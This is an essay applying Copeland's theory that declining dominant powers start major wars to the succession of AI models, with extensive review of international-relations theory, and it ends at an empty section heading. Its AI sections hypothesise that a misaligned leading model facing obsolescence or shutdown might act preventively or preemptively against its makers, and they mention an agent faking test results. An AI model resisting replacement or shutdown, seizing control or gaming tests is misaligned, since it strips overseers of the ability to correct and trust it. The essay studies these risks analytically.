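# Copeland's theory that declining dominant powers start major wars, applied to successive AI models

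## Decline, preventive war and the succession of AI models

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant military powers start major wars when they expect a deep and inevitable decline. He calls this account dynamic differentials theory. Scholars of international relations have debated the question for decades, and many of them think rising challengers start these wars instead. A similar question about AI is whether a leading model about to lose its place would be more likely to turn on the people who build and use it than a newer model still gaining power. Copeland's theory concerns states and their armies, so applying it to AI models is an analogy. How well the analogy holds depends on what exactly the theory covers and on what happens to a model when a better one arrives.

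### War and decline between states

Copeland's theory covers only major wars, which he defines narrowly. A major war involves all the great powers in a system, meaning the states strong enough to put up a serious fight against any other. They fight with everything they can mobilise, and at least one of them may cease to exist as a sovereign state if it loses. Both world wars meet this definition. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was bloody but doesn't qualify, because the other great powers stayed out and neither side was going to eliminate the other as a state.

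By analogy, a major war with an AI system on one side would have to be something like an attempt to take control away from people permanently, though Copeland does not extend his theory this way himself. A coding agent that fakes a test result is misbehaving, but on a far smaller scale.

Decline, in this literature, usually means relative decline, in which a state loses ground because others grow faster, even while it grows itself. Suppose country A has 100 units of power and grows by 2 per cent a year, while country B has 60 units and grows by 6 per cent. After a little over thirteen years, both have about 130 units. A is then stronger than ever but has lost its lead. Leaders in A who can read the trend know this well in advance, which is why expectations matter so much to any theory about decline and war.

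Political scientists also sort systems by polarity, the number of great powers in them. A bipolar system has two, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A multipolar system has three or more, as Europe did in 1914 with Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary. Polarity matters to a declining state because strong neighbours could become its allies, but could also attack it if a war leaves it weak.

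A state that expects to decline can respond peacefully by building up its forces, finding allies, repairing its economy or trying to reach an accommodation with its rival. It can also start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". A declining state expects to lose bargaining leverage and face growing demands, and it may have to fight later anyway, on worse terms. These expectations matter more in its decision to go to war than the immediate dispute does.

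Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is one of Levy's examples. Japan could see its chances worsening because Russia was enlarging its Far Eastern fleet, fortifying Port Arthur and completing the trans-Siberian railway, which would let it move far more force to East Asia.

Levy is wary of the label "preventive war", though, because it builds one cause into the name of the event, and most wars have several. Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war, and prefers to treat it as one motive that can be stronger or weaker. Similarly, even if an AI model had a reason to act before a successor replaced it, that reason would be one of several influences on its behaviour.

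Preemptive war differs from preventive war, though the terms are often confused. A state starts a preemptive war because it believes its opponent is about to attack, and it hopes to gain from striking first. The usual example is Israel in June 1967. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and on 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still dispute whether Egypt would have attacked. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want war but sees no way to avoid it, while a state that acts preventively wants war soon because it fears a worse one later. A believable promise not to attack this month would remove the case for preemption but not the case for prevention, since the opponent would keep growing stronger.

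The state that attacks first is not always the one that wanted the war. A state with a preventive motive may try to provoke its rival into attacking first, so that the rival takes the blame.

### How AI models succeed one another

A laboratory trains a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its weights, the stored numbers that make it up, to improve its outputs. The laboratory then tests the model and releases it through its own apps and through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send the model requests. It trains a stronger model next, often while the first is still on the market. The released model's weights stay largely unchanged, so its abilities stay the same while newer models surpass it, and its decline is almost purely relative for as long as it keeps running.

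The laboratory then withdraws the model in stages. On Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, an "active" Claude model becomes "legacy" when it stops receiving updates, "deprecated" when Anthropic names a replacement and a retirement date, and "retired" when requests to it start to fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic gave 62 days' notice for Claude Opus 4, announcing the retirement on 14 April 2026 and retiring the model on 15 June, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the recommended successor. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Its preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

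A model can lose the lead more than a year before it loses the ability to act. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to the tracking site endoflife.date. GPT-5.1 followed fourteen weeks later, on 12 November, and OpenAI then released GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 while GPT-5 was still in service. OpenAI did not announce GPT-5's retirement until 11 June 2026. The shutdown is scheduled for 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Similarly, Anthropic released its first Fable model in June 2026 and already lists it as legacy, but will not retire it before 9 June 2027, according to its *Claude Fable 5* page.

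So a model can spend most of its working life outclassed but still running, with a fixed end date only for the last few months. Suppose a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who build and use it, resisted its operators. If it resisted because they were about to switch it off, the closer parallel in war would be preemption, with shutdown standing in for the attack. If it resisted months earlier because it expected stronger models to leave it with less and less influence, the parallel would be prevention, which is the subject of Copeland's theory. Both parallels are inferences from the definitions, and a test that threatens a model with immediate shutdown may provide little evidence about prevention.

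A retired model can still be preserved. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison. Anthropic therefore promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use and to record any preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

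A model's stored weights can do nothing until someone runs them, but their owner can bring the model back into use. According to OpenAI (2026), the company deprecated GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, restored it after some paying users asked for more time, and then set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT. Some versions remain in the API until January 2027. States have few equivalents of this kind of reversal. A company may be able to undo a model's "elimination", and the model's prospects depend heavily on what its maker chooses to do with it.

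### Which model leads in late 2026

The lead has been changing hands fast. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's new model of that name as the company's strongest. A day later, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reported that it had scored 59 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only selected cyber defenders could use it at that point. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

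Gemini 4 Carbon led for less than two weeks and lost first place before the general public could try it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives it a score of 65 on the same index, first of 74 models on 10 November.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later, on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was eleven weeks old. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

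Whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 counts as the leading model depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks, ranging from chip design to law, but judge it bad at software engineering. Scholars of war have the same problem when they rank states. Levy objects to reducing national power to a single index and wants separate military, economic and demographic measures, because governments fear different kinds of shifts in power.

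These models have all been released, and "leading model" means the most capable released one unless a laboratory's internal models are specified. Laboratories also run models in-house, and the strongest may be among them. Even a released model can come in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Two copies of the same weights can therefore have quite different power to act, which makes it harder to rank models the way historians rank states.

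### Three pairings of a declining and a rising party

Theories of shifting power require a declining party and a rising one. With AI, there are at least three ways to assign those roles, which lead to different predictions about who would act first.

One pairing treats the leading model as the declining power and its successor, the later and more capable model that takes over its work, as the rising one. Copeland's reasoning, if it carries over, implies that the leading model is the more dangerous of the two, and most dangerous while it still has an advantage to use. The rising-challenger view would instead imply that the successor is more dangerous. This pairing is an inference from Copeland's theory, and it fits awkwardly because the successor may not exist yet when the leading model would have to act. A leading model trying to hold on to its position would thus have reason to act against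 its makers, who are training the successor but in Copeland's terms are neither the declining power nor the rising one.

The argument applies only to misaligned models that can plan. A model that shared its makers' goals would have no reason to fight a better replacement, and one that could not foresee its own decline could not act to prevent it. The theory of war provides no evidence about whether misaligned models that can plan exist.

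Another pairing, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein has explored, treats humanity as the declining power and AI systems as a group as the rising one. Copeland's theory then predicts that people would be likelier to strike first, perhaps by shutting AI systems down while they still can, because they are the dominant power that expects to lose its position. The same model can appear in both pairings at once, declining relative to its successor while AI systems in general rise relative to humanity. The theory makes opposite predictions for these two trends, so anyone applying it has to decide which would matter more to the model.

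In the remaining pairing, both parties are states and AI is a source of power. One state expects a rival to pull ahead because of its AI systems and considers war, or a limited strike, before that happens. This case is closest to those the theories were made for, and it doesn't require a misaligned model. Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can trigger an attack when it would carry the rival across a military threshold, and cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Levy lists technological breakthroughs among the sources of sudden shifts. The list doesn't include AI, but a government that expected a rival's data centres to produce a comparable jump in military strength could reason about them much as Israel reasoned about the reactor. It would also have to ask, as Levy does of such strikes, how soon the rival could rebuild.

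## Copeland's case that declining dominant powers start major wars

Copeland is a realist. Realists explain international politics mainly by power and the search for security, and they start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can protect them from one another. They disagree about which distribution of power is dangerous, and Copeland's theory borrows from three older answers.

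Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau expect war when one state is far stronger than the rest, because it can hope to win, and peace when the great powers are roughly equal. Neorealists, following Kenneth Waltz, think bipolar systems are safer than multipolar ones. Hegemonic stability theorists expect war when a second-ranked state has nearly caught up with the leader. A. F. K. Organski's version of this view is usually called power transition theory.

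Copeland objects that classical realists and neorealists consider the balance of power only at a single moment. The number of great powers can stay the same for decades, so polarity alone can't explain why peace ends in one year rather than another. Measuring current strength also leaves out which states expect to be stronger later. He credits hegemonic stability theorists with considering how power shifts over time, but thinks they are wrong to blame the rising state for starting wars, since it would do better to wait.

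Copeland's own causal variable, the dynamic differential, combines the present gap in military power between great powers with the direction in which leaders expect it to move. Neither predicts much alone. A state with a large lead that it expects to keep has no need to risk a major war. A state that is weak and getting weaker may want to fight but can't expect to win. Copeland later wrote in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) that a state that is weak but growing has good reason to behave moderately and buy time. Only a state that is strong now but expects to be vulnerable later has both the means to fight and a reason to do it soon.

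### What the theory assumes about states

Copeland assumes that states are rational, seek security, and can't know what other states will want in the future. Rational leaders choose the policy that best serves their aims, given the information they have. Security-seeking leaders want their state to survive, and would not start a major war for glory, plunder or an ideology.

Copeland's theory depends heavily on the assumption that states can't be sure of each other's future intentions. A rising state may be friendly today, but its government could fall, or its aims could expand as its army grows. A declining state has to plan for that possibility while it still can. So two states that want only safety may still end up at war.

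Wei Zongyou (韦宗友, 2002), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, a Chinese review of Copeland's book, points out that if every state is rational and seeks only security, then every major war must be a preventive war. This follows largely from the assumptions, because they rule out the other obvious motives. A historian who thinks Hitler wanted conquest for its own sake is therefore disputing an assumption, and refining the later steps of the argument won't settle the disagreement.

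Wei compares the method to microeconomics. To isolate the effect of a change in price, an economist may assume that every firm maximises profit. Copeland likewise gives every state one aim, holds its internal politics constant and asks how its behaviour changes as the balance of power shifts. He thinks trends in relative power can explain when leaders turn to war, settle for threats or compromise. Waltz, by contrast, thought that a theory of the international system could explain only recurring patterns, and that explaining a change within a system required looking inside states.

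Copeland set out further assumptions while defending a later book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). He assumes that leaders value the future as much as the present and neither seek nor avoid risk for its own sake. He also assumes that they act free of domestic pressure and don't care whether they stay in office. Copeland accepts that these assumptions look unrealistic. He holds them fixed to isolate the effect of power, and relaxes them when the records of a particular case contradict them, for instance by showing that a leader could not think beyond the next year.

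### Why third parties raise the bar

Copeland derives three assertions from these assumptions. In any system, a militarily dominant but declining state is the most likely to begin a major war. In a multipolar system it needs marked military superiority before war becomes likely, but in a bipolar system it can attack when the two sides are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker of the two. Major war also becomes more likely when leaders see their state's decline as deep and inevitable.

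The two kinds of system differ because of the states outside the initial fight. Suppose there are five great powers, and the strongest has 100 units of military power while the others have 50 each. The leader is twice as strong as any one of them but only half as strong as all four together. If it attacks the one it fears, the others may join the war against it, since none of them wants to live next to a state that has just conquered a great power. The leader therefore has to be strong enough to fight most of the system at once.

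Levy, summarising Copeland, notes that even a victory could leave the declining state too weak to resist a third power. The chance of finding allies against the rising state also gives it a peaceful alternative. War is therefore harder to win and less necessary.

In a bipolar system these restraints mostly disappear. The declining state has only one opponent to beat, nobody else is strong enough to exploit its exhaustion, and no ally is large enough to restore the balance if the rival pulls ahead. Copeland therefore considers bipolar systems less stable than multipolar ones, the reverse of the neorealists' ranking. In 1996 he objected that their confidence in bipolar stability rested on a single prominent case, the Cold War. When some neorealists worried in the 1990s that the world was turning multipolar again, he replied that a large change in the balance between great powers was more dangerous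 than their number.

Copeland uses "dominant" loosely. If a slightly weaker state in a bipolar system starts a war because it is falling behind, he can count the war as support for his theory, even though the strongest state did not start it. Wars between two great powers therefore test his claim about decline better than his claim about dominance.

### Three kinds of power and three forms of decline

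Copeland separates military, economic and potential power because a state can lead in one and trail badly in the others. Military power is the force a state can use now. Economic power is its total economic activity, which gross national product roughly measures. Potential power covers the resources it could eventually turn into economic output, such as population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

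A country's population shapes its later economic output, and that output shapes its later military strength. A large, poorly educated population may add little to output today but a great deal in thirty years, once the country has built schools and factories. The government can then tax that output to pay for an army. A neighbour forecasting the military balance would learn more from the schools and factories than from the current number of divisions.

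A state can lose ground in three ways, which have different consequences:

- Entrenched relative stagnation sets in when a state's economic, technological and social foundations keep deteriorating compared with those of other states.
- A state may have the strongest army but a smaller economy and less potential power than its rival. Nothing need be wrong at home. Its lead will shrink anyway as the rival develops what it already has.
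- Power oscillations are short-term military or geopolitical losses, which happen when a rival does well for a while in an arms race or gains an ally.

Copeland regards stagnation and an inferior base as deep and inevitable forms of decline. According to Wei, states in either kind of decline generally start a preventive war, in both bipolar and multipolar systems. Wei adds that power oscillations lead to hard-line policies and crises but hardly ever to a deliberate war. This summary is firmer than Copeland's own wording, which concerns only the probability of war. In a multipolar system, a state with an inferior base would presumably still hold back if it lacked the military superiority to win.

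The reasoning is that a government can fix some weaknesses but not others. If a rival has built more missiles, a state can build more too or look for another ally. It can't triple its population or discover oil by trying harder. An arms race may even make things worse for a state with fewer resources, because its rival can eventually outbuild it.

Leaders have to judge which form of decline they face, and Copeland's theory depends on their judgement rather than on what happened afterwards. According to Levy, British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains in power to be temporary, and this was the critical reason for their policy of appeasement. An analyst with a chart of German rearmament could easily miss that expectation. It would also be unfair to test the theory on a decline that nobody foresaw, since a state can't fight to prevent one. Anyone applying the theory therefore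 needs evidence of expectations, which is harder to get than evidence of military strength.

### How a leader chooses between accommodation and war

The second chapter of Copeland's book describes how the rational leader of a declining state would choose among policies that range from mild to severe. The mildest is accommodation, in which the state makes concessions to improve relations. Hard-line policies, such as an arms build-up or an attempt to contain the rival, come next. A state can go further and provoke a crisis, a confrontation meant to force the rival to back down. Major war is the most severe option.

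The leader first considers what will happen if the state does little. The danger is that the state will keep declining and its rival may then attack or use threats to extract concessions. If that danger is small, accommodation is the sensible policy.

If the danger is serious, the leader asks whether tougher measures would stop the decline and what they might provoke. Such measures can run into what realists call the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make its adversary less safe. The rival sees new missiles or a blockade, can't be sure that they are defensive, and responds in kind. A crisis can escalate this way into a major war that neither side chose. In Copeland's model, then, a leader may start a major war on purpose, or may accept some risk of stumbling into one because the alternative is to keep declining.

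A state that starts a major war can lose it and be destroyed, so a leader who seeks security chooses war only when every other option looks worse. The leader will prefer to start a crisis or an arms programme if either could halt the decline at lower risk.

A simplified version of Copeland's reasoning, with invented figures and not taken from his book, shows how these risks interact. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a major war if it attacks today. If it waits, there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will attack later. The state's chance of surviving that later war would be 20 per cent after a deep decline and 60 per cent after a shallow one. A hard line carries a 20 per cent risk of accidental war, which the state would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If the hard line works, it stops the decline, so the state's chance of surviving any later war stays at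 70 per cent. The table gives the state's overall chance of survival under each policy.

| Situation | Wait | Hard line | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep decline that a hard line would stop | 60% | 82% | 70% |
| Deep decline that only war would stop | 60% | 62% | 70% |
| Shallow decline that only war would stop | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| Deep decline that only war would stop, but the rival has just a 10% chance of attacking | 92% | 88% | 70% |
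| Deep decline that only war would stop, but the state has just a 40% chance of surviving a war now | 60% | 56% | 40% |

War is the best policy in only one of the five situations, where the decline is deep, milder measures fail, the rival may well attack and the state is still strong. Relaxing any one of these conditions makes another policy safer. In this simplified version, war beats waiting only if *W* > 1 − *q*(1 − *L*), where *W* is the chance of surviving a war now, *q* is the chance that the rival attacks later and *L* is the chance of surviving that attack. With a deep decline and a 10 per cent chance of attack, starting a war today would make sense only if the state had a better than 92 per cent chance of surviving it.

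Much of Copeland's argument also depends on the assumption that leaders don't discount the future. In the situation where war comes out best, waiting carries a 40 per cent risk of destruction and war a 30 per cent risk. A leader who counted destruction later as half as bad as destruction now would treat the 40 per cent as 20, and would wait. Patrick Shea, one of Copeland's critics in McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, argued that a theory about the future needs to let this weighting vary.

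Evidence about real leaders is mixed. Levy notes that elected politicians bear the consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which should make them more patient with decline than Copeland assumes. But psychologists have found that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and discount future losses less than future gains. Leaders who believe their state is declining may therefore gamble on war when a risk-neutral leader would not.

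Levy adds that the speed of a rival's rise matters. Leaders who can't tell how far a rival will rise may take a fast rise as a sign that it will rise far. A fast rise also leaves less time to build weapons, find allies or reach an understanding. In Copeland's terms, speed could make a decline look deeper and rule out milder remedies, even if the final balance of power would be the same.

### Expectations about trade, and the later books

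The 2000 book left open why leaders come to expect decline. In his later work, Copeland argues that trade is a large part of the answer. *A Tragic Choice* (Copeland, 2011) applies the idea to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Other countries had restricted trade during the Depression, and Japanese leaders expected to lose access to resources they badly needed. They foresaw economic and military decline and chose war as the lesser of two evils.

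Japan does not fit the original theory well, though. Levy calls it an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger opponents whose lead is growing. In 1941 Japan was one of several great powers, and not the dominant military one. So even if Copeland is right about Japanese motives, the case supports his claim that fear of decline causes wars, but not his claim that a state needs marked superiority to act on that fear.

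His 2014 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, turned the point about trade into a general argument. He illustrates it with two states, X and Y, that each begin with an economy of 100 units. Trade raises Y's economy to 110. If X later cuts the trade off, Y's economy falls to 85, below where it began, because Y has reorganised around imports it no longer gets. Copeland measures Y's dependence by the whole drop of 25 units. X gains less from trade, reaching 107, and would fall only to 95, so its dependence is 12 and it has less to fear from a break than Y does.

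Y might return to 100 over five years, but Copeland thinks this would be little comfort. By then X and two neighbouring states might have grown to 120, 130 and 115, which would leave Y the weakest of the four even though it had recovered everything it lost.

Y's leaders base their decisions on how much trade they expect in future. Copeland argues that Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914 but had reason to expect other powers to cut it off, which made its leaders more pessimistic than its level of trade would imply. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in the early 1970s but expected to trade more, which gave both a reason for restraint.

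Whether a state's decline is inevitable can depend partly on another government's choices. A state that falls behind because of an embargo could recover if the embargo ended, whereas one that falls behind because it has fewer people can't get them from its rival. Copeland therefore expects leaders to try diplomacy before they fight. The Japanese government held three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 and moved decisively toward war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relax the sanctions.

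Copeland reports that his argument about trade at least partly explains 65 per cent of forty periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and 87 per cent of the thirty in which economic dependence played a part. Benjamin Fordham, his severest critic in the roundtable, objected that the sample consists of crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out great powers that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Such a sample can show that pessimism about trade often comes before conflict, but not how often states are pessimistic about trade and stay at peace.

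Fordham also doubted that Copeland could set domestic politics aside. Japanese leaders may not have mentioned domestic pressure when they decided to attack, but assassinations and other brutal forms of selection had helped determine who those leaders were. A different group might have chosen differently under the same embargo. Copeland replied that he had tested domestic explanations in every controversial case. He argued that scholars should use historical evidence to decide whether domestic factors matter, rather than build them into every theory.

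In *A World Safe for Commerce*, which covers American foreign policy from the 1760s onward, Copeland adds that great powers try to expand the areas in which they can trade securely, in case they are cut off later. They also have to worry that expansion will make them look aggressive and provoke the hostility they fear. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* calls this combination "dynamic realism" because it combines the views of realists who stress the need for more power with those of realists who stress the danger of a spiral of hostility.

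The 2000 theory treats uncertainty about the riser's intentions as a fixed assumption. The remaining addition in the 2024 version is that leaders try to work out whether the rival is rational, whether it wants security or something else, and how it might change. According to the Independent Institute, a state that comes to see its rival as less rational, or more interested in glory than safety, will expect less from future trade and take a harder line. The rival may respond in the same way, worsening relations.

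Copeland also qualified his view of rising states. In the 2024 book he writes that a state may turn to harder policies while still rising if it believes it will otherwise soon peak and start to decline. His examples are the United States after 1895 and China after 2007. The motive is still fear of decline, so the theory holds, but it becomes harder to apply because one has to know how long a rising state expects its rise to last, as well as which states are rising and which are falling.

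When Copeland applied his theory to China in 2000, he saw the United States as the state to watch. It led comfortably in military, economic and potential power, so he recommended continued engagement with China. He thought a harder choice might come in a decade or two, when American policy would depend more on how deep and inevitable American leaders thought their own decline was than on China's goodwill. By 2024 he was also warning about Chinese fears. Responsible Statecraft reports that he argues all-out economic containment could push China toward conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea, and that the United States should combine military deterrence with reassurance about trade.

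### Conditions for a deliberate major war

The following conditions come from Copeland's assertions, his assumptions and his model of how leaders choose. He treats war as probabilistic, so the conditions make a deliberate major war more likely but don't guarantee one.

1. Superiority: the declining state is strong enough now to have a real chance of winning a major war. A state that has already lost its military advantage has usually waited too long.
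2. Polarity: the number of other great powers determines how much superiority it needs. Against a single rival, rough equality may do. With several great powers in the system, it needs a marked lead over each of them.
3. Depth: its leaders expect to fall far enough that the rising state could threaten its survival. Losing first place is not sufficient if second place would be safe.
4. Inevitability: they expect the fall to happen if they keep to their present policy. Stagnation and an inferior economic base usually meet this condition, and temporary setbacks do not.
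5. Lack of milder remedies: no change of policy short of war, whether an arms programme, an alliance, a deal or a crisis, would halt the decline at a lower risk. A decline can be inevitable under the present policy and still have a peaceful remedy.
6. Fear of the riser's future intentions: the leaders can't count on the rising state to leave them alone once it is stronger. If they could, even a deep and irreversible decline would give them little reason to fight.

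## The case that rising challengers start major wars

In Copeland's theory, a state that expects to keep rising has almost no reason to start a major war. In power transition theory, the best-known rival account, that state is the most likely to start one. Organski introduced power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), which describes the world as a pyramid with one dominant power at the top, the other great powers below it and weaker states lower still. The dominant power uses its strength to create an international order, the rules and customs that govern matters such as trade and territory. This order favours the dominant power and its friends, so a state that grows strong later may have the power of a leading state but few of the privileges.

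Organski expects war when a rising state is both dissatisfied with the international order and nearly as strong as the dominant power. A satisfied state has little to fight about, and a much weaker one couldn't hope to win. Organski's followers treat the two states as roughly equal once the rising state has 80 per cent of the dominant power's strength, as Levy explains in a review for *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). They usually measure strength by economic output.

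Power transition theory uses dissatisfaction to explain why some transitions lead to war and others are peaceful. The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880, and the two countries did not go to war. Power transition theorists say this is because the United States was content with the order Britain had built. They point to the countries' shared institutions, American distance from European affairs and the profits British investors made in America. This is plausible, but the theory then needs a measure of satisfaction that doesn't depend on whether war broke out. Researchers have tried comparing states' alliances and the interest they pay on loans. According to Levy, they haven't agreed on a measure, and most tests of the theory leave satisfaction out.

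In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) and *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988), Robert Gilpin argues that the dissatisfaction arises because states grow at uneven rates while the hierarchy of prestige, the division of territory and the organisation of the world economy change more slowly. As one state gains on the leader, others side with one or the other, until each side treats any gain by its rival as a loss. A small dispute can then set off a war over who will lead the system. Gilpin's model is Greece in the fifth century BC, where growing trade and sea power favoured Athens over Sparta, whose strength rested on farming and a land army.

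The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Athens' growing power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) covers sixteen power transitions since the late fifteenth century. By his count, three quarters of them ended in war (Defense Priorities, 2022). But the count mixes contests for a single region with contests for world leadership, and it doesn't show which side started the wars. Thucydides also attributed the alarm to Sparta, which was the dominant power.

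### The argument that a riser should wait

Copeland objects that power transition theory doesn't explain why a rising state would attack when it could wait. In a few years it would be stronger, so it would lose less in the same war and be more likely to win. He thinks this holds whatever the state wants, since even one that fights for status rather than safety would gain more status by winning quickly from a position of strength.

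According to Levy, Organski conceded that it would be "foolish" for a rising state to attack while it was still weaker, but still expected the challenger to do so to speed up the transition. That view rested on a handful of cases from the 1930s. When Organski and Jacek Kugler studied the question more thoroughly in *The War Ledger* (1980), they concluded that the challenger attacked only after it had overtaken the dominant power.

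Copeland's objection is much weaker against a challenger that behaves this way, because it has waited. But the theory's supporters then have to explain why the dominant power let itself be overtaken. Ronald Tammen and other followers of Organski argued in 2000 that a preventive war would break the dominant power's own rules and unsettle its allies. Levy finds this unpersuasive because allies who like the existing order should worry more about a new power replacing that order than about a breach of its norms. Tammen and his colleagues also reported that the latest research had found war more likely before the overtaking than after it, which reopened the question of timing.

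Copeland also uses Organski and Kugler's evidence against them. They found that Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913 and had a significant advantage over it by 1939. In Copeland's terms, a state that has passed the old leader is itself the dominant power, so the next question is whether it expected to decline. Organski and Kugler argued that the two sides were still nearly equal when allies were counted, because Germany's coalition had not yet overtaken Britain's.

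Scholars can always repair a theory this way, so it matters whether the repairs produce new predictions that can be tested. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought a research programme healthy if its revisions did so, and DiCicco and Levy (1999) applied his standard to work on power transitions in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*. They judged the work to be progressing in general, but found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars begin and who starts them.

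### Reasons a riser might not wait

A riser may expect the dominant power to attack it first. If Copeland is right about declining states, this fear is reasonable and could lead the riser to start a preemptive war, but the underlying cause would be the dominant power's decline. The riser would still do better to avoid provoking the dominant power and delay war, unless a surprise attack would give it a large advantage. Power transition theorists cannot easily use this reply, because if dominant powers are as reluctant to fight preventive wars as Tammen and his colleagues suppose, risers have little to fear and even more reason to wait.

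Another reply is that the riser has to put up with an order it dislikes while it waits. Woosang Kim and James Morrow model the choice between waiting and fighting in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). Florida State University's lecture notes *War and Power* work through their model step by step, though they misname Morrow as Powell.

In the model, two states dispute a territory while one gradually overtakes the other. They fight only if both are willing. A war fixes their shares of the territory for the rest of the period, and the riser can expect a larger share the later the war begins. The declining state resists the riser's demands until a critical date. After that, fighting is no longer worthwhile, so the declining state concedes whatever share the riser could have expected to win. The riser must therefore weigh fighting now, while it is weaker, against accepting the present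 division until the concessions begin.

Suppose the shift takes twenty years, the two states are equal at year ten, and the declining state will start to concede then. The figures are invented, but they fit the model's equations for risk-neutral states. If the riser fought at year five, it could expect to win 45 per cent of the territory but would lose the equivalent of half a year's full control in the war. Holding 45 per cent for the remaining fifteen years, minus that loss, is worth 6.25 years of full control.

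If the riser holds only 10 per cent of the territory and waits, it gets five more years at 10 per cent and then ten years of concessions that average 55 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 6.0 in total, slightly less than war. If the riser already holds 30 per cent, waiting is worth 7.0, so it should stay at peace. A sufficiently dissatisfied riser can gain by attacking before it catches up, as Organski said.

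The result depends on how far ahead the riser's leaders look. Suppose they also cared about the following twenty years, when they could expect to hold 60 per cent if they had waited and 45 per cent if they had fought. Waiting would then be worth 18 years of full control in total, and war 15.25. The model supports Organski only if the riser is impatient, which Copeland's assumptions rule out.

Kim and Morrow find that, for typical values, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is more dissatisfied, tolerates more risk or expects a war to do it less harm. It is also more willing to fight when it is rising slowly, presumably because it gains less by waiting. The declining state resists for longer when its decline is fast. A rapid shift in power therefore makes the rising state more patient and the declining state more willing to fight, which is closer to Copeland's theory than to Organski's.

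The model is less informative about how the declining state's attitude to risk affects the outcome. Kim and Morrow concluded that a cautious declining state would resist for longer. Florida State University's notes show that this result depends on the formula for how much the state values each share of the territory. With another reasonable formula, bolder states resist for longer over the middle of the range. The notes give a reason for using the second formula, which is that it treats the two states' attitudes to risk in the same way, but they don't settle the question.

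Kim and Morrow deny that equality has any special importance for the timing of war. A foreseeable shift should have the same effect on a riser's demands whether it brings the riser to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the declining state's strength. Their statistical analysis also showed that measures of a state's power have to include its allies' support. Declining states tend to look for allies, so a riser may become stronger than its rival long before it becomes stronger than the rival's coalition. Dating a power transition by comparing only the two states' economies may therefore give the wrong date.

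Kim and Morrow also doubt that either side chooses a major war. They argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They also argue that grievances should not build up over decades, as Gilpin supposes, if the declining state can see its position weakening and makes gradual concessions. In their view, shifts in power cause small wars, which grow when other great powers have disputes of their own to settle. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, and the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia. This argument is also a problem for Copeland, because the leaders in his theory may knowingly choose a major war.

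A rising state might also attack out of emotion. The political scientist Steve Chan suggests that envy, anger and resentment can link a shift in power to war. Levy finds this plausible and thinks it could explain why some rising states attack too early. But this is a weak defence of power transition theory, which mostly assumes rational states and has no account of how they bargain. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino have complained that the theory's supporters rarely check historical cases for the motives it assumes.

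### Powers that expect their rise to stall

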